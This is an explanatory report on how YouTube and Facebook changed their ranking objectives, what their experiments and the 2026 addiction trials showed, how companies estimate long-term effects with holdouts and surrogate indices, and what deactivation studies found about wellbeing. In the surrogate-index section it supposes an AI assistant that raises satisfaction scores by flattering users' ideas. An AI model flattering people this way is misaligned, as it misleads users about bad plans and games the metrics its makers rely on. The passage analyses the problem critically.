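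By 2024 Google had replaced the hand-built formula on YouTube with a learned one. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose primary objective is to maximise the satisfaction a viewer accumulates from watching over time, without letting other objectives fall below set minimums. For each video, the system estimates how much more satisfaction the viewer would accumulate after clicking on it than after leaving the page, a difference called the video's "lift". Leaving has some value because people who leave one page often come back through another.

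To test whether the comparison with leaving mattered, the researchers set its value to zero. Satisfaction from the page's own suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for that page would have counted the worse version as an improvement. With the full design, the main satisfaction metric rose by 0.21% at the first launch and by another 0.66% after a later refinement. Wu and colleagues call their objective long-term, but the system learned from the past few days of behaviour and the tests lasted about a week.

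A system with several objectives can also drift unintentionally. When Google used fixed weights, one change to the network's architecture moved a secondary objective by 13.15%. Once the system adjusted the weights itself to meet the floors, the same change moved it by only 1.46%.

### Where the objectives stand now

YouTube's algorithm now has the goals of long-term viewer satisfaction and helping each viewer find videos they want to watch, but it still uses the older measures. Goodrow describes the signals as building on each other. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, shows how this works in the current system. The network behind YouTube's homepage still centres on the chance of a click, and many of its other predictions concern what viewers do after clicking.

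Zhang and colleagues added predictions about pairs of actions, such as whether someone will both click on a video and save it. For some videos, a save signals a wish to watch again, while others are worth a click but only one viewing. In their test on notifications, YouTube sent 7.2% fewer, while daily active users rose by 0.17%, valued watch time rose by 0.19%, and the number of people opting out fell by about 1%. On the homepage, the first launch raised valued watch time by 0.05% and use of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, by 0.10%. The engineers count both as gains and describe their results as improving engagement and satisfaction together, with no trade-off.

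Nearly all of these figures come from YouTube or its parent company, which chose what to measure and what to publish. Zhang and colleagues note that some of their metrics may be proprietary variants of the ones they name, so an outsider cannot recalculate valued watch time or check which videos it promotes. Higher ratings also do not show that viewers were better off over months. In February 2026 Goodrow testified in court in Los Angeles that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", and the plaintiff's lawyer challenged this by pressing him on the billion-hour target (The Straits Times, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*). The jury found against YouTube, which appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

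## What did Facebook's experiments find, and what did it change?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was YouTube's co-defendant in the Los Angeles trial, and outsiders know more about its experiments than about YouTube's. Meta's analysts published the result of a long test of notifications. Reporters obtained internal documents about a 2018 overhaul of the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, and about a 2020 attempt to demote harmful posts. Lawyers suing the company brought to light a study of people who stopped using Facebook. These results are not a fair sample of what Facebook found, because companies tend to publish results that make them look good, while leakers and lawyers pick out the damaging ones.

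### Fewer notifications

For more than a year, Facebook compared a control group with users who received only the few notifications it judged relevant to them. The second group spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year it was spending more time there than the control group. Meta's analysts published the result in 2022 under the title "Notifications: why less is more", and claimed that user satisfaction had also risen.

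*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. They listed some exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of what users see, and gave the notification test as one example.

The likely reason is that people learn how useful notifications are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Facebook sends someone ten notifications a day and they open 5%, for 0.5 visits a day. If it sends only the best three and they open 10% of those, visits fall to 0.3. But if the person gradually learns that the notifications are worth opening and starts to open 20%, visits rise to 0.6. A team that judged the change on its early results would have dropped it, and few companies can run many tests for a year.

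Instagram's engineers found a quicker way to cut unnecessary notifications. Choosing recipients by how likely they are to click favours people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one user opens Instagram on 95% of days with a notification and 94% without, while another opens it on 30% of days with one and 20% without. The first user is far more likely to respond, but the notification adds only 1 percentage point to their chance of opening the app, compared with 10 for the second. Meta (2022) described a model that chooses recipients by this added chance. With it, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than it had with the click model, and engagement did not decline.

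Ranking by predicted clicks also makes notifications repetitive. An Instagram user who has recently tapped mostly on Stories (short-lived posts) may get only Stories notifications, even though they also like the app's videos. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that balances predicted engagement against variety. Facebook's notification system now also predicts how likely a user is to turn off push notifications, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

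Time spent recovered in the Facebook test, which is good evidence that pestering people eventually leads them to spend somewhat less time on Facebook. The only evidence on whether the people who came back more often were glad they did is Meta's claim about satisfaction.

### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research finding that passively consuming media on Facebook was worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. He also expected time spent to fall and presented this as a sacrifice, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed,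 announced that the ranking would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and place them higher. Axios reported that Facebook would also stop measuring success by time spent and use engagement such as comments instead.

At the end of that month Facebook announced that use had fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5%, in the last quarter of 2017. That was about two minutes a day per daily user. The fall came before the News Feed change, and WBGO (2018) reported that it reflected earlier steps, including changes to video recommendations. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, instead attributed it to the new ranking. The number of daily users rose slightly over the same quarter, and advertising revenue for the year grew by nearly 50%.

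According to the leaked documents, Facebook also had a motive that it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts by individuals. The new objective was therefore meant both to help users and to reverse the decline in engagement, and Facebook chose a measure that directly served the second purpose.

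Facebook called the measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and scored it in points. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that emoji reactions had counted for five times as much as likes since 2017. The headline singled out anger, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the weight applied equally to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad".

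The weight on comments mattered more. In 2018 BuzzFeed published a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments on Facebook, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments earned 480,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

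The change met its own goals. In tests from August 2018, time spent was lower, comments were falling more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. According to one memo, people also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

The surveys were less clear. Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Yet in a holdout test that year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from leaked documents, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the new ranking with those kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would normally detect an effect of about 0.02 standard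 deviations, so the result is fairly precise. It is also disappointing, because Zuckerberg had justified the change by its benefit to wellbeing.

Both sets of survey results can be right, because comparing users with a holdout group doesn't detect changes that reach everyone. Publishers and politicians were changing what they posted, and the holdout group saw those posts too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers collected similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

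Facebook adopted the objective for users' wellbeing, relying on research about people interacting with each other, but it went wrong because Facebook used comments and reshares as a countable substitute for those interactions. The points system gave a comment calling a stranger an idiot the same 30 points as congratulations on a new baby, adjusted only for who was talking to whom. The heavy weight on comments and reshares also gave publishers a reason to start arguments. Facebook's data scientists blamed reshares in particular, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violence were "inordinately prevalent" among them.

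They proposed fixes. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this part for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. That April Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change beyond those topics. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a proxy for another goal, but by then it was protecting the metric itself.

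Facebook argued that no ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. Much of the evidence for an angrier feed is testimony from interested parties. Peretti depended on Facebook for traffic, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. One analysis found 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covered the 15 months after the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, and the crisis alone could explain the rise. The tests of downstream MSI are stronger evidence, because Facebook changed one part of the formula and false content became less common. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

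### "Bad for the world"

By 2020 Facebook was also surveying users on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world", especially those in the top 1% or 2% by reach. Some employees found this alarming, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times story based on internal documents and interviews.

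Unlike YouTube's star ratings, the question asks about a post's effect on everyone. A user can enjoy a vicious political joke and still think it does harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that former employees say Facebook picked the question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation, which let it justify demotions with users' own opinions.

A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts lower in the feed. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in a summary. It then tested a weaker demotion on a larger set of posts. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

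A weak demotion can cover more posts than a strong one and still remove fewer from view. Suppose a provocative post has an engagement score of 10 and its neighbours score 4. An 80% cut lowers its score to 2 and moves it below them, but a 30% cut lowers it only to 7, so it stays on top. The posts that stay on top after a weak demotion are the most engaging ones, which in Facebook's surveys were also the most likely to do harm.

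Bing's team had also chosen sessions as its measure, because it expected satisfied people to return more often. At Facebook, sessions fell with a change that users' own answers supported. People may have come back less because the feed was duller, or because they no longer had an argument to check on. The session count would be the same either way.

Nobody outside the company knows how far sessions fell, or whether they would have recovered. Sigerson and colleagues describe a separate test that gives some reason to think they might have. Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, most importantly those that demote clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The comparison is loose because the "bad for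 the world" model demoted other kinds of post, but a short test of a quality change is the kind most likely to get the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

Other experiments used milder signals. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted answer to a "worth your time" survey to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A later experiment used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who take both results from leaked documents, give no figure for either experiment's effect on sessions.

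Facebook did once accept a larger change without knowing how much engagement it would lose. Days after the US election of November 2020, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score of news publishers' quality. Mainstream outlets became more visible and fiercely partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Facebook told Roose and colleagues that it never makes a News Feed change solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no power over such decisions.

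### Project Mercury

Unlike these experiments, which all compared one version of Facebook with another, Project Mercury compared using Facebook with not using it. The public account of the project comes from school districts across the United States that are suing Meta, Snap, TikTok and other companies over harm to students. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, their filings claim that Meta began the project in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interactions.

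According to court filings, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work, never published the result and "lied to Congress about what it knew", in the words of a brief quoted by Legal Reader. These are allegations, and the companies are contesting the case.

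According to the filings, Meta objected that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. The objection has some merit, because people who quit Facebook know that they have quit, and someone who has read for years that it makes people miserable may expect to feel better and say so. Independent researchers' deactivation experiments have the same problem. But that is a reason to design a better study, and Meta allegedly stopped studying the question instead.

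If the filings describe Mercury correctly, its results also help explain why Facebook's other tests found so little. The new News Feed ranking did not measurably change wellbeing. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general wellbeing did not change. A feature is a small part of a product, so its effect on mood may be too small to detect even if the whole product has a detectable effect. However, the published excerpts from the filings don't give the size of Mercury's effects, and a week is too short to show whether they last.

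### The trials over young users

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman whom reports call Kaley or KGM, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed features including recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications for her body dysmorphia, depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, which lasted seven weeks. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms, known that the design was dangerous, failed to warn users and caused her substantial harm, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026).

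The jury awarded $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta and 30%, or $1.8 million, to YouTube. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first in which a jury treated social media apps as defective products. The plaintiff's lawyers had focused on how the companies designed the services rather than on what other users posted.

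The jury also saw an internal Meta document reporting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13 (The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). A product team would ordinarily welcome such high retention, but the plaintiff's lawyers presented it as evidence that the company was keeping children as users.

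Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". The verdict concerned one woman, Kaley, who was not randomly chosen from the apps' users, so it can't settle how the apps affect the average teenager. The deactivation studies measure averages over many people, so they can miss severe harm to a few.

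The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case that had little to do with ranking objectives. It found that the company broke state consumer protection law and failed to protect children from sexual predators. A Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict in Kaley's case, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach a jury. School districts and state attorneys general had hundreds more suits waiting at the time of the verdict, and the first of those were due for trial later in 2026.

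## How long does it take to see a long-term effect, and can a short test predict it?

It took Facebook a year to learn that sending fewer notifications would raise use, and few tests last nearly that long. Sigerson and colleagues cite the practice of 13 organisations, where most experiments ran for two weeks or less. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a study of a long test at the music service Pandora, reports that many firms call an experiment "long-run" once its result is statistically significant, even if users are still adjusting to the change.

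Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant gain had later become a significant loss, or the reverse, and found none, which fits the workshop's view that effects rarely change direction. But there is little public evidence. Companies reserve long tests for their most important changes, and they stop tests that begin very badly, so nobody knows how the stopped tests would have ended.

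One exception came from Bing, which once deliberately made its search results worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Kohavi and colleagues could only infer such a fall in return visits from the earlier bug. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but Goodrow credits it with raising watch time later.

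The size of an effect can change a lot over time even when its direction stays the same. A Pinterest experiment with badges raised daily users by 7% soon after it began, but by only 2.5% in the long run. In Pandora's test of how many ads to play, some effects more than doubled between the second month and the end of the first year.

On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users has a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If the rest arrives along a smooth exponential curve, the share visible after t days is:

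share visible = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

A two-week test would then catch about 28% of the effect, and a three-month test about 88%.

### Holdouts, post-periods and fresh cohorts

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a long holdout, which can also cover many launches at once. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests every day, and Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms keep a group of users out of all of them to measure their cumulative effect. The Facebook users who see no ads are in such a group.

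A holdout that covers a year of launches doesn't show which of them helped. It also takes engineering work, and the users in it miss any real improvements. A holdout for a single feature avoids the first problem but has another, which Google ran into when it studied ad blindness.

Google wanted to know how much of a fall in clicks came from users learning rather than from the immediate effect of a different page. The immediate effect is much larger, and it shifts with the season and with every other update to the search engine. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that it was basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

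Their first solution was a post-period. One group sees version A and another sees version B for several months, and then both see A. Because both groups now see the same pages, any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what they saw before. But the researchers learn nothing about the slow effect until the treatment ends.

Their second solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Each day, Google picks a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally sees version A and shows them version B for that day only. Comparing them with the people who have seen B for months isolates the effect of learning, because both groups see the same version on the same day.

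An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Version A has ten ads on a page and version B has twelve.

| Group | Version seen for the past three months | Version seen today | Clicks per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 1.00% |
| Fresh cohort | A | B | 0.90% |
| Long-term treatment | B | B | 0.80% |
| Long-term treatment, in the post-period | B | A | 0.89% |

The drop from 1.00% to 0.90% is immediate, perhaps because the two extra ads are less relevant. The further drop from 0.90% to 0.80%, a fall of 11%, comes from learning. Comparing 0.89% with 1.00% in the post-period also gives a fall of 11%.

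Google used the daily cohorts to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. Users became less willing to click after some changes and more willing after others, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. In each case, their behaviour approached a new stable level along an exponential curve, at roughly the same rate. The conference paper behind the post, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), measures quality by the ad's relevance and how good the page it links to is.

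These results led Google to adjust the auction that decides which search ads appear. In 2011 it gave more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. On phones the learning effects were strong, and the company cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and his co-authors write that both users and the business gained. This is Google's own account, but a company that earns its money from ads has little reason to invent an argument for showing fewer.

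Google identified users by cookies, small files in the browser, so it could follow only people whose cookies lasted. This could have biased the results, but the researchers pointed out that ad quality predicted the effects, which a bias in cookies wouldn't explain. The measure was also narrow, because a user who stops clicking on ads has learned something about the ads and may still be happy with the search results.

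Each study took about three months, and Google needed a faster way to judge everyday changes, so the researchers used the completed studies to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from quick measures of ad quality. They had very little data to build it with, because each study supplied only one data point. The model worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

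### The surrogate index

In medicine, researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival because it changes sooner. *The Surrogate Index*, an economics paper by Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), generalises this idea by combining several early measures into one prediction. The method needs an experiment to show how a change affects the early measures, and longer-term data on other people to show how those measures relate to the final outcome.

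In the simplest case, the relation is a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's past data give:

change in month-12 active days = 0.2 × change in early active days + 0.5 × change in survey score

A month-12 active day is a day in the twelfth month after a change on which someone uses the product. A short test of a new version finds that early use falls by 0.30 days and the survey score rises by 0.20 points. The index then predicts a change of 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × 0.20 = +0.04 month-12 active days. A team using the index would launch the new version, though looking only at early use would have led the team to reject it.

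The prediction is correct if three conditions hold:

1. **Unconfounded assignment.** Nothing apart from the change itself makes the treatment group differ systematically from the control group. Randomisation takes care of this.
2. **Surrogacy.** The change affects the final outcome only through the early measures in the index. Once those are known, knowing which version a person saw adds nothing.
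3. **Comparability.** The same early measures lead to the same final outcome, on average, in the experiment as in the past data.

Athey and colleagues prove that these conditions can't be tested with the two sets of data alone, because neither set records both which version a person got and that person's final outcome. Only a long experiment provides both. They had one, a trial of a California job-assistance programme that began in the late 1980s and followed people on welfare for 36 quarters (nine years). In Riverside County, the programme raised average employment over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

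The researchers then pretended to have only the first few quarters of data from Riverside, and fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the index's predictions with the assumption that the early effect would last.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment (points) | Index prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
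| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true long-term effect, seven and a half years before that effect could be measured directly. The programme got people into work quickly, but the control group slowly caught up, so the early effect was almost twice the long-term one.

After one quarter, though, the index was worse than the simple method. Its standard error was only 0.3 points, so a reader would have been confident that the programme did very little. Sigerson and colleagues warn platforms about the same problem. An index varies less than the outcome it predicts, and its narrow margin of error doesn't account for the chance that its assumptions are wrong. The researchers who tested the index could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had data for the other thirty. They propose building a library of indices that have passed such tests,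 so that later studies of similar programmes needn't wait.

### When a better score predicts the wrong thing

The decision in the invented example depends on the weight of 0.5 on the survey score. If that weight were below 0.3, the index would predict a loss. Companies often estimate such weights by comparing users, and users who give high scores may differ from the rest in ways that also keep them active. For example, someone with a lot of free time is likely to use an app heavily both this month and next year. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that ignoring such hidden influences makes an index overestimate long-term effects. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which early engagement rises but retention falls.

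Researchers compared the results of Pandora's experiment after 21 months with what several standard methods would have estimated from observational data. Those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one of several attempts to relax the assumption that there are no hidden influences.

Even a correctly estimated weight applies only to the kinds of change it was estimated from. Suppose the 0.5 comes from years when an assistant's scores rose because its answers became more accurate, and people who got accurate answers kept using it. A new version raises the score by 0.20 by praising users' ideas, with no effect on early activity. The index predicts a gain of 0.10 days. But some users will find out months later that a plan it praised was bad. Their loss of trust lowers use in month 12 without showing up in either early measure, so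 surrogacy fails. Comparability fails too, because the same satisfaction score no longer leads to the same later use.

In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases well as long as the ads are informative. A clickbait ad gets clicks without making anyone want the product, so an index based on clicks would wrongly predict more sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site would reduce the error, because clickbait raises clicks but not time on the site. An assistant's makers could add similar measures, but they would have to anticipate flattery to know which ones to add.

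A short-term metric can also stop predicting a long-term one when a team tries to raise it directly. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day 7, it will raise engagement that day without doing much for engagement on day 60.

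A more basic limitation is that the index predicts whatever final outcome the company chose. If an assistant flatters people, those who enjoy the praise might keep coming back for a year. The index would then predict active days correctly but score a harmful change as an improvement. Someone who uses an assistant to prepare for an exam, passes it and needs less help afterwards would count as a loss. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that retention targets for assistants generally reward continued interaction even when a person would be better off with less of it.

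A company could instead build an index to predict wellbeing. It would have to survey users a year after a change and relate their answers to early measures, ideally across many randomised changes. Ranking changes affect wellbeing so little that each experiment would need thousands of completed questionnaires, and the index's weights would still be noisy. Active days are easier to predict because the company's servers already record them.

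### Which proxies companies use

Most participants in the 2026 workshop preferred simple predictions. They found it hard to beat using the short-run version of an outcome to predict the long-run one, such as using the change in daily users after a week to predict the change after six months. Managers also want to know why an index moved, which is harder to explain with a complicated model. A simple proxy does badly when the outcome is rare, as with travel bookings, or when a company can raise revenue now in ways that reduce later use.

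The participants also preferred weights learned from past experiments to weights learned by comparing users, provided a company has run enough long experiments. An index needs at least as many long experiments as it has components. It also works best on changes of the same type as the ones tested, so a company can't safely apply weights learned from notification experiments to ranking changes.

Chance differences between groups can mislead analysts who use past experiments to learn whether early measures predict late ones. If a treatment group happens to contain slightly more enthusiastic users than its control group, both its early and late measures will be higher, even if the change did nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, these differences make the two measures look strongly related. Analysts can see this by randomly splitting users into fake groups and finding the same pattern.

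Sigerson and colleagues describe several remedies. Meta's researchers published a method in 2026 that uses past experiments to predict the long-term effects of new ones while limiting the influence of noise. Netflix's researchers, in 2025, compared decision rules by how well each would have done on past tests, without trying to establish why the rule worked. Another remedy is to split each experiment's users in two at random and take the early measure from one half and the late measure from the other, so that both measures reflect the effect of the change but not the same chance differences between users.

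*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an earlier Netflix study, compared an index with two-month results. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a test had a significant effect, but always answering "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not significant. Of the changes that the index favoured, the two-month result also favoured 79%. The index found 65% of the changes that the two-month result would have led Netflix to launch.

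Those results are useful to a company choosing among hundreds of small changes. But two months is a short time for the effects in question here, and Netflix was predicting its own business measures. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with revenue over 18 months, and the two gave indistinguishable estimates once the index had more than a month of data. Revenue that a company collects regularly is probably easier to predict than whether a user will think, a year later, that an assistant's advice was good.

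### Waiting times and release dates

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face the same problem when they change a model or its standing instructions as feed companies face when they change a ranking. One difference is how quickly the product changes. In its account of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each combined many smaller adjustments. OpenAI then released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

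Those three releases came 97 and 29 days apart. If a new model's effect on daily users had the one-month half-life found on social media, about 89% of it would have appeared by the end of the first gap and 49% by the end of the second. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published the half-life for an assistant. To measure the effects of GPT-5.1 over a year, OpenAI would have had to keep some users on it for eleven months after its successor came out.

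Some effects probably take longer to appear than a change in visits. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. They became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A rating at the end of a conversation would have recorded the productivity gain but missed the loss of expertise.

More computing power would shorten some of this. Analysts could fit an index and check it against every past experiment in hours instead of weeks. A company with spare hardware could also run several year-long comparisons at once by keeping several older models running for small groups of users. It would get results more often, but each would still be for a year-old model.

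The wait also includes the time needed to tell an effect from chance, which larger tests shorten. At two weeks, when 28% of the effect is visible, a test needs about 13 times as many users to detect it as it would once the full effect had appeared. A service with enough users can run a test that large, but the extra users help only if the early effect has the same sign as the long-term one. In Facebook's notification test, it had the opposite sign.

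People take time to learn to ignore bad notifications or to find out how an assistant's advice worked out, and more computing power can't shorten that time. If subscriptions renew every 30 days, a test can't measure second renewals until the second month ends.

A surrogate index lets a company skip this wait only if it has already run long experiments on similar changes. When a new model affects users in a way that earlier models did not, the company has no such experiments from which to learn the index's weights. Even if it starts one on the day of release, it must wait a year for the month-12 result.

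## Did the new objectives make users better off?

Facebook's survey found that its 2018 ranking made no difference to general wellbeing, and the gains YouTube reports from valued watch time are in ratings, viewing and return visits. Independent evidence on wellbeing comes mostly from experiments in which people leave a platform and from comparisons of feeds that rank the same posts differently.

### Leaving the platform

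If Facebook changes people's mood only slightly, reordering its posts is unlikely to change it much. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarised, and reported higher wellbeing. The gain in wellbeing was about as large as the 0.09 standard deviations from paying people to cut their phone use.

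After the experiment, participants used Facebook much less and put a lower price on it. The researchers take this as a sign that the usual estimates of Facebook's value to its users may be too high, possibly including the $3.40 a day that Goodman and colleagues calculated.

Before the 2020 presidential election, two of the same economists helped lead an experiment about twenty times larger. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they had quit for a study, which reduces the problem Meta allegedly saw in Project Mercury, its own deactivation study. After the election,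 a survey asked how much of the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

The table compares the results with other differences in mood that the paper cites. The last column shows where the median person would end up after a change of that size, if moods follow a bell curve.

| Difference | Size (standard deviations) | New percentile, starting from the 50th |
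|---|---|---|
| Six weeks off Instagram instead of one | 0.041 better | 51.6 |
| Six weeks off Facebook instead of one | 0.060 better | 52.4 |
| An average psychological intervention | 0.27 better | 60.6 |
| Change in young people's mood, 2008 to 2022 (a different index) | 0.37 worse | 35.6 |
| Republicans compared with Democrats in the study | 0.48 better | 68.4 |

The effects are small, as Reason (2025) said in reply to a post on X that called the results "shocking". Reason also said the study had found little evidence that social media hurts its users, but the evidence for the Facebook effect is strong, because that effect remains statistically significant after a correction for the 61 outcomes the project tested. The Instagram effect does not remain significant, so it could more easily be due to chance.

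Several features of the experiment could have made the effects look smaller than the harm people associate with social media. The survey ran for two weeks after the accounts came back, so someone who answered on the last day was describing four weeks, two of them with the app available again. Participants also spent all of the time freed from Instagram, and most of the time freed from Facebook, on other things on their phones. For Instagram in particular, the experiment mostly measured whether the app is worse than whatever else people do on their phones. Goodman and colleagues, who paid people to cut down instead of quitting, found that more of the time moved offline, 39% of the time taken from Facebook and 29% of the time taken from Instagram. More of the Instagram time went to YouTube than to any other app.

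The participants' friends also stayed on the app. The students' willingness to pay to switch off TikTok for their whole campus suggests that part of the harm comes from everyone using it. If so, one person's leaving does little to remove that part. Allcott and colleagues point to a study of Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when a large share of a student's friends would have joined at around the same time. The study found that students' mental health worsened, but Facebook had no news feed then, so the result may not apply to today's product.

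The experiment included only people willing to leave Facebook or Instagram for $25 a week. This probably excluded the most attached users, which limits what the results can show about people outside the experiment. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are only suggestive. Eight of the paper's 27 authors worked for Meta, though the research agreement gave the academics the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

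### A feed in order of time

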